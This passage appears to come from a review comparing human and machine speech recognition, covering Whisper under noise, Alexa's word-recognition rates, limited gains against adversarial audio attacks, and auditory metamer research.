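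The gap between people and machines has narrowed for natural or random disturbances. GPT-4 can restore words that earlier translation systems couldn't use, and Whisper handles ordinary noise well. Even here, comparisons with people remain difficult. *Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations* compares Whisper with people on artificially degraded speech, and notes that published human scores depend heavily on the test material and on practice. Some studies gave listeners hours of training.

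Commercial products may also recognize words without context less accurately than people do. *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools* (2025) reports that Alexa recognized 89.7% of common, distinctive words spoken at medium speed, compared with 94.7% for people in an earlier study. When the words were rare, resembled many others and were spoken fast, Alexa recognized 59.8% and people 85.0%. The researchers suggest this may be partly because Alexa was trained on meaningful sentences and the test gave it no helpful context.

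The evidence for improvement against deliberate attacks is weaker. In Olivier and Raj's tests, larger versions of Whisper resisted attacks better, but training on far more varied data did not seem to help by itself. In 2026, Pizarro and colleagues' attacks still made Whisper produce the attackers' chosen sentences nearly every time.

Feather and colleagues also tested five image networks trained on larger datasets, and people still couldn't recognize metamers made from the networks' last stages. They did not run the same comparison for speech, and their auditory networks identified single words instead of transcribing sentences. It is therefore unknown whether a metamer made for a large modern recognizer would sound like speech or like noise.
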